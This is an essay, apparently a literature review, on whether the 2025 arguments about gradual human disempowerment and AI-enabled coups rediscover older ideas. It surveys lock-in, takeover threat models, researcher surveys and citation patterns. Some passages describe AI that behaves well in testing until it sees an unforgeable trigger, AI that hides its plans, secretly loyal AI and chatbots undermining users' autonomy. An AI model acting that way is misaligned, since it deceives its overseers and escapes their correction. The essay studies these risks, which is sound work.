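An institution could respond by avoiding such arguments. It could settle for a tolerable decision, train simple systems to recognise the troublesome argument, and keep judges from ever hearing it again. An extreme institution might halt philosophy, and even technology. This is why confidence is greater about a society that stays on Earth, which could survive for millions of years without ever facing a new question. But a society that stopped developing technology too early might be unable to leave Earth before the ageing Sun made it uninhabitable.

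Testing could also miss a disloyal AI that behaved well until it saw a signal the testers couldn't produce. One such signal is the factors of a very large number, which can be practically impossible to find but take only one multiplication to check. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising a system closely whenever it receives such an unprecedented input. They would also try to read its intentions from its internal workings, but they are unsure how readable future AI will be.

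The alignment problem is easier for lock-in than in the classical takeover argument. AI of about human level is enough, and a dominant institution doesn't have to hurry, because it can ban AI that is more efficient but less reliable. If nobody solves even this easier problem, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to end up ruling the world, rather than human politics to continue as usual.

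### Old age, asteroids and rebels

AI would also solve the problem of succession, which Caplan thought did the most to soften communist rule. Solving succession alone may not help a dictator much, because an immortal ruler still has to deal with rebels and foreign armies. Finnveden and colleagues cite a then-unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, which suggested that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if ageing were eliminated.

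He also has to survive natural disasters. Ord estimated the existential risk from them at about 1 in 10,000 for this century. If that risk stayed constant, the chance of at least one such catastrophe in a million years would be 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. The claim about millions of years therefore depends on machines being hardier than people, which is plausible. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the sky with dust, which kills plants and the animals that eat them. Machines that ran on nuclear power could last until the dust cleared.

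To guard against rebels, a regime could assign a full-time AI watcher to each person. In 2022, hardware with at least roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. Eight billion watchers would have cost about $700 trillion a year, about seven times world output. But the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. At those rates, the watchers would cost between $2 trillion and $120 trillion a year ten years later. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough, because the regime mainly has to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, and from escaping into parts of space it doesn't control.

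A regime could become permanent in stages. It could make itself secure for ten years, use those years to become secure for another 20, then for another 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". But if the regime has a 10% chance of falling in every term, however long the terms become, its chance of surviving ten terms, or 10,230 years, is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%, and it will eventually fall. If the risk instead halves each term, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the regime has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. A regime can therefore become permanent this way only if its security improves much faster than new dangers appear.

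### Confucians and molten glass

MacAskill's book compares society to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools and sets. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) identifies three contentious claims behind this comparison: that society is still fairly plastic, that people can shape future values, and that history tends to move from plasticity to rigidity.

His historical example is ancient China. From about the sixth century BC, Confucians, Mohists, Daoists and thinkers later called Legalists offered rival philosophies, in a period known as the Hundred Schools of Thought. The Qin state, which favoured Legalist ideas, conquered its neighbours and tried to end the debate by burning books and killing scholars. Its dynasty fell after about 15 years.

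Under the Han dynasty that followed, Confucians at first had little power. According to an early Chinese history, one of them insulted a Daoist classic in front of the empress dowager and had to fight a boar in a pigpen. Emperor Wudi employed only six Confucian officials in half a century, but twelve reached leading positions during the 25-year rule of the later emperor Xuan. *Short summary of What We Owe the Future* notes that once Confucianism became influential, it stayed so for over a thousand years.

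This is good evidence that a philosophy can rise partly by luck and then outlast many governments. It is weaker evidence for permanence, since Confucianism eventually lost its official position and the Qin attempt to impose one set of ideas failed within a generation. MacAskill was cautious about other historical evidence, and removed a discussion of "persistence studies", which trace present conditions to events centuries ago, after critics questioned their methods and a review he commissioned left him doubtful.

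He expects AI to make values last longer because software can outlive the machine it runs on. For example, a 1977 version of the video game Pong is still available online, but the original 1972 arcade machine ran no program, so preserving it means preserving its circuits.

### Would the values stay the same?

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson agreed with most of the book but disputed this part. He argued that companies, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change a great deal. Software is immortal too, he said, but people keep changing it and it consistently "rots". He also doubted that AGI would keep its values in a separate part of its mind, where learning couldn't affect them.

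These examples show that immortality doesn't guarantee stable values, but they are weaker evidence about an institution whose main aim is stability. Cities change because residents die and newcomers want other things, and companies change their software because customers ask for new features. Unlike them, an institution built for stability could restart its original decision-makers from a backup whenever there is a dispute.

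The difficulty of specifying a complex goal makes it less likely that the founders will preserve what they wanted, but it doesn't make the result easier to undo, because a badly specified goal can last as long as a good one. Suppose the founders want to preserve democracy, but their AI learns to check only that elections take place on time and that officials count the votes correctly. The AI would then protect a system with only one candidate on each ballot.

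### If nobody wins

Hanson's other objection was that MacAskill assumed some power would take over the world. Hanson thought the only remotely adequate route to this was a sudden leap by one AI, which he had long considered unlikely. He added that even a power that ruled the Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. This weakens the claim that lock-in could last forever, but a tyranny that lasted a billion years would still be very bad.

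MacAskill's 2025 essay offers several replies. A country could use AI to lock in its own constitution without ruling anyone else. Two countries could have their military AI systems enforce the same treaty, if each could verify what the other's systems were loyal to. If defence became much easier than attack, a balance of power might last indefinitely. New weapons eventually overcame castles and trenches, so this last reply works only if technology keeps favouring defence until nothing important remains to be invented.

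Space could make early advantages permanent. If nobody can conquer an occupied star system, the first groups to settle the stars may keep them. In a Forethought discussion, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson consider a nearer-term case, in which SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity. They discuss whether the United States could then shut rivals out of space and how those rivals might fight back. A lead in rockets would not by itself give the United States control of space, since other countries can build rockets too, but they would have to do so before the United States could stop them.

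In a world of automated governments, rival countries would protect people less than Bostrom's list of outside checks suggests, because a loyal AI official would have no reason to envy freer countries. The communist officials Caplan described did envy them.

### Things worth making permanent

Finnveden and colleagues think some lock-in might be good. People may want to secure basic human rights, or to permanently prevent the use of a weapon that could destroy civilisation. An institution could resist all change except from approved sources, such as voting or moral reflection. MacAskill writes of a "lock-in paradox", in which people have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He would like humanity to spend centuries debating what a good future is before it does anything irreversible.

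Hanson thought this remedy could itself cause lock-in, because an authority strong enough to protect such a long debate, and to limit competition between countries in the meantime, would also be strong enough to freeze its own values. This objection is serious because MacAskill's plan depends on people later giving up an extraordinary amount of power. *Better Futures*, the Forethought series that includes MacAskill's 2025 essay, proposes explicitly temporary commitments as one way to keep options open. For example, two countries might agree to let AI enforce a treaty that expires after 20 years. But whoever benefits from the treaty would have 20 years to arrange its renewal, so the expiry date would have to be enforced by someone who gains nothing from an extension.

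MacAskill's personal estimate is that about a third of the variance in how good the future could be will disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This estimate depends heavily on his view that AGI will probably arrive soon and enormously speed up technological progress.

### Permanent for whom?

Lock-in can provide the permanence that both 2025 arguments depend on, but it fits the argument about coups better. A plotter who has seized the leading country and commands obedient AI could become the dominant institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe, with a goal and the means to preserve it. This supports C6, the premise that those who seize power could keep it indefinitely. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on LessWrong, similarly describes how secret loyalties, open loyalties and better surveillance could turn a coup into a totalitarian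 regime.

In gradual disempowerment, no founder chooses a goal and commits resources to protecting it, so D5, the claim of irreversibility, needs other support. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that values might stabilise by default if no major inventions remained, people stopped ageing, anyone could easily align AI with any goal, and no goal gave an AI an advantage over others. The last condition is hard to reconcile with D3, the premise that competition drives the loss of human influence. If caring about people doesn't put an AI at a competitive disadvantage, firms and states have less reason to abandon human interests. A government that no longer needed its citizens could still deliberately lock in its own rule, but that would add a step to the gradual account.

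Finnveden and colleagues list democratic decision-making, a ban on certain weapons, reverence for a particular religion and the wishes of a particular group among the goals an institution could preserve. The same backups and restarted judges would protect a parliament or a dictator, depending on who controls the AI and the armed forces when the institution begins.

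## How much attention these ideas received before 2023

By October 2022, the date on Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's essay about lock-in, Bostrom had been writing about the slow loss of human values for more than 20 years. Whether that worry and the worry about rule by a small group were still marginal depends on whether "marginal" means that few people read about them, that most researchers thought them unlikely, that few people worked on them, or that funders gave them little money. One of these can be true without the others. For example, nearly everyone has heard of asteroid impacts, and experts consider a catastrophic one very unlikely this century, but governments still pay astronomers to look for dangerous asteroids.

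### What 75 researchers expected

The best evidence of which scenarios researchers considered likely comes from *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021). In August 2020 they sent an online survey to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, who were either independent or at organisations such as the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI and Russell's centre in Berkeley. Of these, 75 (56%) replied. They were asked to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely it was that each of five scenarios, or something else, had been responsible. In earlier surveys, AI experts had instead estimated how likely a catastrophe was.

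| Scenario | What goes wrong | Nearest worry of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. | Neither |
| Influence-seeking | Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and the systems later fail catastrophically. | Neither |
| Measurable goals | AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people permanently lose some influence. | Gradual disempowerment, in part |
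| War | AI contributes to a war between humans that would otherwise not have been catastrophic. | Neither |
| Misuse | Somebody deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe. | AI-enabled coups, together with terrorism |
| Other | Anything else | Possibly either |

The second and third scenarios are the two parts of Christiano's "What failure looks like". The median answer was 10% to 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for the sixth option. The means were higher, at 15% to 18% and 25% respectively. These researchers therefore considered misuse and the story about measurable goals about as likely as a hostile superintelligence, the scenario that had started the field.

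Respondents disagreed a great deal, even though the medians were similar. The middle half of the answers covered between 15 and 31 percentage points, depending on the scenario. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett published only a summary, which reports this spread separately only for superintelligence, where the middle half ran from 5% to 20%. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, yet 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios.

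Another measure is the answers' average distance from the mean, which was 9 to 18 points. If the respondents had split into six equal groups, each completely certain of a different answer, the figure would have been about 28. The respondents were also unsure of their own answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (picking answers at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about the odds of a fair die).

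Scott Alexander described the unpublished full paper in Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. The median respondent put the total risk of a catastrophe from AI at about 10%, though estimates ran from 0.1% to 100%. Multiplying the medians gives roughly a 1% chance of catastrophe through misuse, and about the same for superintelligence. These figures are rough, because the product of two medians need not be the median of the products. People who worked on policy gave somewhat more weight to war and misuse, while technical researchers gave more to failures of optimisation. Alexander, reading the graphs by eye, estimated the difference at something like 10% versus 15%.

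### What the survey can't tell us

The survey measured opinion in August 2020, although the results came out in June 2021. Respondents had not yet seen Garfinkel's essay on democracy or Critch's production web, and their answers don't show what researchers think today.

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett also chose whom to ask, and everyone they invited had already decided that risks from AI were worth a career. The 60 people who didn't reply could have changed the results considerably. For example, 69% of respondents said they now thought the superintelligence scenario less likely than in their first year in the field. If all 75 answered that question, this is about 52 people. Among all 135 invited, the share could be anywhere from 39%, if nobody else had lowered their estimate, to 83%, if everybody else had. Some respondents may also have lowered their estimate because they came to expect that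 something else would happen first, not because they doubted the arguments for superintelligence.

The definition of a catastrophe also caused problems. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett counted any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out that this technically includes a nuclear war in 2050 that happens because nobody has yet built the AI that would have prevented it. One respondent remembered being unsure whether to count such cases. The scenarios could also overlap, and the researchers advised readers to treat the results only as a rough guide.

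The main difficulty is that neither gradual disempowerment nor concentration of power had its own option in the survey. "Misuse" covered both a general who seizes the capital and a terrorist who releases a pathogen, so two people who both answered 12% might have feared quite different things. Alexander's explanation of the category mentions a dictatorship that uses AI to crush dissent and billionaires who become a permanent oligarchy, but these examples are his own. The option about measurable goals covered only AI that pursues the wrong targets. Someone who expected people to lose influence to AI that followed instructions would have had to choose "other", which was possible because the definition included futures in which humanity survives but falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. The "other" option had the highest median, but most of the scenarios respondents described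 under it had no public write-up.

The survey suggests that researchers also considered risks other than a sudden takeover plausible. The median respondent gave a combined 50% to the three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control, leaving half for war, misuse and everything else. The survey doesn't show how much of that half respondents assigned to coups or to gradual disempowerment.

### What researchers analysed

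Clarke, Carlier and Schuett noted that superintelligence had received far more scrutiny than the other scenarios, although respondents found them all about equally likely. Most of the alternatives existed only as blog posts, without the detail of a book or the checks of a journal. The three researchers also thought that almost all the alternatives had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2004 are much older, so this is a judgment about what people in the field were discussing. It suggests that few of them had taken up his early arguments.

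In DeepMind's *Clarifying AI X-risk* (November 2022), eight members of the company's safety team, including Rohin Shah, reviewed the most popular "threat models", or accounts of how AI could lead to catastrophe, and sorted them by technical cause and path to disaster. The causes were specification gaming, in which training feedback rewards the wrong behaviour, and goal misgeneralisation, in which the feedback is good but the system competently pursues some other goal in a new situation. The path could be a misaligned system that seeks power, or complicated interactions among many systems that people depend on and can't easily stop.

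Five of the threat models combined both causes and ended with a system that seeks power. The team agreed on a similar threat model of its own, in which developers train a large model with human feedback and it acquires a goal they didn't intend. The model plans how to achieve that goal and hides its plans, while key people fail to understand the early warnings.

DeepMind's researchers asked which story was most likely if misaligned AI had caused a catastrophe, and they deliberately left out threat models in which the main problem is poor human decisions about how to use AI. Their review therefore doesn't show that they thought coups or gradual disempowerment unlikely. It is better evidence of how the field divided its effort. They looked for the most popular writing on technical causes and found several detailed accounts of power-seeking. For interactions among many systems, their table had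 question marks where they knew of no threat model involving goal misgeneralisation, and they said they hadn't analysed such cases very much.

In *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) reviewed research on how AI might permanently change science, cooperation and conflict, the distribution of power, the way societies form beliefs, and the values that steer the future. They distinguished between sudden and gradual gains in power. In the sudden kind, which they modelled on the Spanish conquest of the Americas, a group with much stronger AI overpowers everyone else. In the gradual kind, labour's share of income falls almost to zero, and the few people who own most of the capital end up controlling the future. They compared this to the way Western habits of thought spread through much of the world because of the economic and military success of the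 societies that held them.

They found many ways AI could concentrate power but "little analysis" of the long-term effects. Their section on values treats misaligned AI as the main way people could lose control of the future and calls value erosion a second, "less explored" concern. They also made a useful addition to Bostrom's argument about digital minds: competition can't make human lives arbitrarily bad, because people need some minimum of wellbeing to keep competing, but digital people might have no such minimum.

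Two people who had just read through the literature were well placed to say what it lacked, although their conference paper was nine pages long and they didn't count publications. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, from the same year, likewise names misaligned AI as one of the risks that existential risk researchers discussed most, and asks them to consider less powerful systems too.

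### On the list, without a research programme

Some machine learning researchers named the slower dangers. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) listed eight speculative hazards, two of which are close to the worries of 2025. One was enfeeblement, the loss of skills that Russell had described. They expected organisations to hand control to AI voluntarily to keep up. Displaced workers might find it hard to return to their industries, and people would have little incentive to learn. The other was value lock-in, which could happen because technology perpetuates the values of one powerful group, or because several groups get stuck in a bad arrangement that none can leave.

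The paper then lists 12 research directions, none of them specifically about enfeeblement. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggested that three would help: getting AI to reason about ethics, training it to make moral decisions, and making it averse to power. All three change what an AI system aims at, which might stop it from pushing people aside but gives a hospital no reason to keep training doctors once machines make better diagnoses.

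They also rated every direction from one to three for importance, neglectedness and tractability (how much progress more work is likely to bring). Here are four of the ratings.

| Direction | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency (understanding how a model works inside) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Value clarification (AI that does moral philosophy) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
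| Cooperative AI | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Of the research directions that Hendrycks and Mazeika rated, cooperative AI is the closest to the problems Critch described, which involve many firms and AI systems. They rated none of the others as more important or more neglected, but considered cooperative AI hard to make progress on. They called their ratings rough estimates.

### What newcomers read

Courses show what people entering the field were expected to know. According to *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application*, the latest group in this online programme based in Cambridge had about 150 participants and 25 facilitators as of late 2021. "What failure looks like" was a core reading in the week on threat models. In the last of the seven main weeks, on AI governance, participants read Dafoe's 2020 essay, which describes value erosion, and part of Bostrom's paper on the vulnerable world.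 The assigned part ends where the section on preventive policing begins, so participants could finish the course without reading about Bostrom's worldwide surveillance system or its dangers.

A later version of the *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, from 2022, kept Christiano's post as a core reading. Governance now shared its week with mathematical research on agents and career advice. Richard Ngo, who compiled both versions, introduced the two parts of Christiano's story as examples of outer and inner misalignment, which are technical problems with how developers train AI. A participant could read about people slowly losing influence and conclude that the solution was a better training method. That reading is fair, since Christiano had presented both parts as failures of intent alignment, but it means the best-known account of gradual loss of influence taught newcomers more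 about alignment than about institutions.

These courses were for people with technical interests, and the Cambridge organisers released a separate governance track in November 2021. A syllabus also shows only what a teacher assigned. Still, a popular introductory course made one version of these ideas compulsory reading, so some people very likely read about them.

The main difference today is that courses name the two worries more directly. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an eight-week introductory reading group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its page for *Week 4*, on threat models, lists gradual human disempowerment and power concentration alongside bioterrorism and cyberwarfare.

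Citation counts could overstate or understate the attention these ideas received. Someone can cite "What failure looks like" only for its second part, or Bostrom's vulnerable world paper only for what it says about engineered viruses. Counting such citations would exaggerate interest in disempowerment or surveillance. Many of the relevant texts were blog posts, which academic indexes cover poorly, so citation counts could also miss most of the discussion.

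### People and money

Few people worked on these questions at first. Dafoe described the new governance group at Oxford as almost a dozen people, but that count included everyone there who worked on any aspect of AI governance, from arms races to patents. They can have spent only part of their time on the concentration of power.

Funding is harder to judge. The Cambridge course assigned Luke Muehlhauser's 2020 account of grants in AI governance, so at least one funder was supporting the subject by then. But we could learn little about funding for the two worries from a total for governance, because the same grant to an institute might pay for work on nuclear stability, export controls or coups. Somebody would have to go through the individual grants and check what each researcher did with the money. Until then, the claim that funders neglected these ideas is unproven, though it is plausible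 given how little analysis Clarke and Whittlestone found.

### Why work lagged behind belief

By 2022, many researchers had read at least one account of gradual disempowerment, and the survey suggests that they took misuse about as seriously as a hostile superintelligence. But few had studied gradual disempowerment or misuse in detail.

One explanation is that the field inherited its subject from its founders. Bostrom and Yudkowsky supplied the original scenarios, and a chapter of *Superintelligence* was still core reading in 2022. But Bostrom had also written about value erosion, totalitarian rule and surveillance. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett regretted labelling the first scenario in their survey "Superintelligence", because the book contains many scenarios and this was just the one they thought most people remember. The founders may therefore have influenced the field mainly through the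 parts of their work that readers passed on.

*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) suggests a different cause. Researchers used "long-term" both for much more advanced AI and for effects in the distant future. People who confuse the two may overlook the distant effects of less advanced AI. A gradual loss of influence is easy to overlook because it could begin with existing systems and take decades to become serious. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* supports this account, since it describes one community that studies existential risk from human-level AI and another that studies present harms, such as unfairness. The explanation works less well for coups, which require very capable AI and so fit both senses of "long-term".

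Researchers may also have believed that alignment was more neglected than other problems, or easier to make progress on. Hendrycks and Mazeika gave all four of their alignment directions the highest rating for neglectedness, and rated honest AI as more tractable than cooperative AI. If others agreed, the choice to work on alignment was reasonable. But they gave transparency the lowest rating for both tractability and neglectedness, so many people were evidently willing to work on a hard problem. Another argument was that it makes no difference who controls an AI if nobody can control it. That is a reason to start with alignment, but not for everyone to do so. How far either belief guided people's choices is conjecture.

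Another possible explanation is that machine learning researchers had no method for studying social processes. They can train a model to lie and test whether a detector catches it, but they can't run an economy twice, once with human workers and once without. The remedies that Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed for enfeeblement fit this explanation, because a laboratory can build each of them into a model. The pattern continued after "Gradual Disempowerment" was published. In April 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, named structural risks as one of four areas of risk but concentrated on technical approaches to misuse and misalignment, even though Dafoe was a co-author.

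However, other fields had suitable methods. Garfinkel borrowed a theory of democracy from economists, Dafoe used political science, and Clarke and Whittlestone drew on history. The lack of a method can explain why engineers stayed away from these questions but not why so few social scientists took them up. Perhaps they hadn't heard of the questions, or doubted that AI would become capable enough to make them urgent.

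Finally, researchers may have been reluctant to enter politics. Writing about coups means discussing presidents, generals and the executives of AI companies, some of whom may be paying for the research, so it is more likely to give offence than writing about hostile machines. This is also conjecture. The governance agendas of 2018 discussed authoritarian states openly, which counts against a general avoidance of politics. They contained little about developers seizing power, which is more suggestive of reluctance but has other possible explanations, such as the five-year limit that Brundage and colleagues set themselves. Interviews with people who chose their research topics in those years could help to settle the matter.

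## Rediscovery or new concern, premise by premise

Texts published before 2023 state nine of the 12 premises of the two 2025 arguments outright and only imply the other three (D4, C3 and C4). But no single text states more than four of the six premises about gradual disempowerment, or more than three of the six about coups.

In the table, S means a text states a premise, even if only as a condition or for one part of society. I means the text only implies the premise, and a dash means the premise is absent. In brief, the premises about disempowerment are that AI can replace people (D1), that institutions serve people because they need them (D2), that competition drives the replacement (D3), that losses in one institution worsen losses in others (D4), that the loss is irreversible (D5), and that aligning each AI with its operator isn't enough (D6). The premises about coups are that rulers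 have needed helpers (C1), that AI can replace the helpers (C2), that AI could be openly loyal to a leader (C3) or secretly loyal to someone (C4), that a few people could have exclusive access to the strongest AI (C5), and that they could rule indefinitely (C6). The last column shows whether the disempowerment paper, the coup report, both or neither cite the text.

| Text | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | D5 | D6 | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 | C6 | Cited in 2025 |
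|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 and 2004 | I | – | S | – | S | I | – | – | I | – | I | I | Disempowerment (2002 only) |
| Caplan, 2008 | – | – | – | – | – | – | I | – | – | – | – | I | Neither |
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence*, 2014 | S | – | S | – | – | – | – | – | I | – | S | I | Both |
| Alexander, 2014 and 2016 | S | I | S | – | I | I | – | – | – | – | – | – | Disempowerment (2016 only) |
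| Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018 revision | – | I | – | – | – | – | S | S | – | – | S | I | Neither |
| Dafoe, 2018 agenda and handbook chapter | S | S | S | I | I | I | S | S | – | – | I | I | Neither |
| Christiano, 2019 | I | – | S | – | I | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | Disempowerment |
| Russell, 2019 | S | – | – | – | I | S | – | – | – | – | – | – | Both |
| Dai, 2019 | I | – | S | – | – | I | – | I | I | – | – | – | Neither |
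| Bostrom, vulnerable world, 2019 | I | – | – | – | – | – | S | S | – | – | – | I | Neither |
| Althaus and Baumann, 2020 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | I | – | – | I | Neither |
| Critch and Krueger, 2020 | S | S | I | – | S | I | – | – | – | – | – | – | Disempowerment |
| Critch, 2021 | S | S | S | I | S | I | – | – | – | – | – | – | Neither |
| Garfinkel, 2021 | S | S | – | I | – | I | S | S | – | – | – | – | Neither |
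| Finnveden and colleagues, 2022 | S | – | – | – | I | – | – | I | I | I | – | S | Coups |
| Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022 | S | – | S | I | I | – | – | – | – | – | S | I | Neither |

### The close calls

The most debatable entries are those for D6. Russell gets an S because the people in his account lose their skills to machines that do exactly what they ask, although he was writing about skills and upbringing, not firms and governments. Christiano gets a dash because he presented both halves of his post as failures of intent alignment. This may surprise readers who know the post as the classic account of gradual loss. Critch gets an I because he set out to describe a disaster that alignment alone wouldn't prevent, but later accepted the word "misaligned" for his automated companies.

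Every entry for D4 is marked I because the earlier writers described effects in only one direction. Garfinkel explained how workers who lose their economic value could lose their political power, but not how the state might then deepen their economic losses. Kulveit and colleagues claim more generally that harmful influence can spread in any direction among the economy, culture and the state.

Caplan gets only an I for C6 because the permanent tyranny he describes lasts because no free countries exist, and it doesn't need AI. Finnveden and colleagues get an I for C4 because they described an AI that behaves well until it receives a signal its testers can't produce. A conspirator could use the same method, but in their account nobody made the AI disloyal on purpose.

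Stricter marking wouldn't change the pattern much. If every I were replaced with a dash, nine premises would still have a clear precursor, and D4, C3 and C4 would have none. D6 is the least secure of the nine because it depends on Russell alone.

### What the 2025 authors cite

Nine of the 17 works that Kulveit and colleagues discuss in their section on related research date from before 2023. These include Bostrom's 2002 paper, Alexander's 2016 essay on automated companies, and Critch and Krueger's report.

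Some of the older works come from outside the usual AI safety circles. In 2018 the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz considered what would happen if AI could replace human labour and also multiply quickly. As Kulveit and colleagues summarise it, the resulting competition could make basic necessities unaffordable for people and leave them too weak to defend their property rights. This argument, made seven years before Kulveit and colleagues' paper, contains most of the case for absolute disempowerment. In 2021 Leggett described corporations as single-purpose machines that have many of the legal rights of people but no conscience. He argued that where the law is weak, a company can even have a legal duty to harm the public if its shareholders gain from it.

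Kulveit and colleagues say their contribution is to generalise earlier work on how AI affects these systems in isolation. They are in effect claiming D4 as their own, which agrees with the table.

"Gradual Disempowerment," by Kulveit and colleagues, cites Christiano but misdescribes his argument. It says he argued that sudden disempowerment is unlikely. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong post pointed out that Christiano's 2019 post includes a scenario of sudden disempowerment. Christiano had rejected a different scenario, in which an AI that nobody knew was powerful launches a surprise attack.

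A close resemblance does not show influence either. Dafoe's handbook chapter and Garfinkel's essay both state D2, but Kulveit and colleagues cite neither. They support D2 with Tilly's history of European states and research on oil states, while Garfinkel relied on Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of democracy. Political scientists and economists had long argued that rulers make concessions to people they need, so two writers who each applied that idea to automation would reach similar conclusions without reading each other.

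The gap is wider for coups. Four of the texts in the table state both C1 and C2, and Forethought lists none of them. It lists *Superintelligence* and *Human Compatible*, but as reading on misaligned AI and the alignment problem. For the coup argument itself, it cites only one text in the table, the essay on lock-in, which supports C6. For the rest, it uses research on coups and democratic decline, such as Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* (2014) and a dataset of coups between 1950 and 2010, along with recent experiments on AI models with hidden behaviour.

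Missing citations are weak evidence that these researchers hadn't encountered the older ideas. They move in overlapping circles, and people often pick up arguments in conversation. Early drafts or interviews would give better evidence than a reference list.

### Authors who appear twice

David Krueger co-wrote the 2020 report with Critch and later co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment". He is the only one of that paper's six authors who also wrote one of the texts in the table, though another, Kulveit, commented on Christiano's post in 2019. The paper's acknowledgements include Carl Shulman, who disputed the details of both Christiano's and Critch's stories and co-wrote the lock-in essay.

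Two of the coup report's three authors had written on related questions. Lukas Finnveden was the lock-in essay's lead author. Tom Davidson had written about AI safety before but was new to the subject of human power grabs. His 2020 study of Christiano's story, with Alexis Carlier, was about how economists model disloyal agents, and AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) introduces him as a researcher on the speed of AI progress who had turned to coups "more recently".

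The disempowerment paper therefore cites more of its precursors than the coup report does, but has fewer returning authors. Which of the two appears more continuous with earlier work depends on whether continuity is measured by citations or by authorship.

### The bridge from 2023 to 2024

Writers returned to these ideas before January 2025. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argued that evolutionary pressure generally favours selfish species, which would probably include future AI systems, and that this could lead to human extinction. This is Bostrom's argument about competition, with AIs in place of uploaded minds. Critch and Russell published the revised production web story the same year, and Kulveit and colleagues write that one of the risks in that paper "matches ours".

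Atoosa Kasirzadeh came close to D4 in 2024. She contrasted a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms from AI gradually weaken economic and political structures until some event sets off an irreversible collapse. Her accumulative catastrophe depends on that final event, whereas in "Gradual Disempowerment" people could lose their influence while the economy kept growing and nothing collapsed.

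Critch gave the most alarming estimate. In 2024 he wrote that people faced an additional 50% chance of gradually ceding control of the Earth to AI after its development, in a way that ends in extinction. He placed 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040, and expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050. He thought the main cause would be automating enough industries to sustain an economy without humans. In 2021 he had put the chance of a similar outcome this century at 10% or more. The two estimates don't cover exactly the same event, and the earlier one is only a lower bound, but they suggest that he had become much more worried about a mechanism he had already described.

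The coup argument has a weaker connection to earlier writing. Forethought cites *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* from 2023, but that paper's warning about concentrated power concerns governments that overreact to misuse. It doesn't explain how a company's chief executive could take over a country.

### Attention after January 2025

80,000 Hours, which gives advice on careers that address global problems, covered both subjects soon afterwards. In 2025 it published a profile of gradual disempowerment and a long interview with David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper. When Davidson posted Forethought's report on the EA Forum, he mentioned recording a podcast episode with 80,000 Hours. He also discussed coups on the podcast AXRP in August.

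*A gradual disempowerment reading list* (Collins, 2026) gives a useful picture of the literature 16 months after the paper. Collins compiled it in May 2026 after taking an AGI strategy course from BlueDot Impact, which trains people for work on AI safety. Seven of the ten readings under "The core thesis" date from 2025 or 2026, and the oldest is Christiano's 2019 post, which Collins calls "a precursor". Bostrom, Alexander and Dafoe aren't included, so a newcomer who started from this list would date the idea 17 years too late.

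The list also includes a study from an AI company, Sharma, McCain, Douglas and Duvenaud (2026), which examined conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. In Collins's summary, they found patterns in which the chatbot undermined users' autonomy, and the potential for this seemed to be increasing. Douglas and Duvenaud had also co-written "Gradual Disempowerment", but the study measures something much narrower than that paper's claim. For example, a man who lets a chatbot decide whether he should leave his wife has given up some control over his life, but his government still depends on tax revenue from him.

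The growth is real, but much of it comes from a few people. Of the four organisations that Collins lists as working on the risk or at least noting it, two have members who helped write the paper. Interviews and reading lists also contain little information about funding. Funders may have paid for a good deal of new research, or a small group may have become better known without growing much.

### The case for rediscovery

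Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the paper, writing in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that he had been "trying to say a version of this for a while now, with little success". He called it the Phase 2 problem. After people solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse in Phase 1, they still have to stay in control of the future even though AI is better than they are at nearly everything. He thought the argument was even stronger than the paper claimed, and hoped that this more formal and credible version would finally get through to people.

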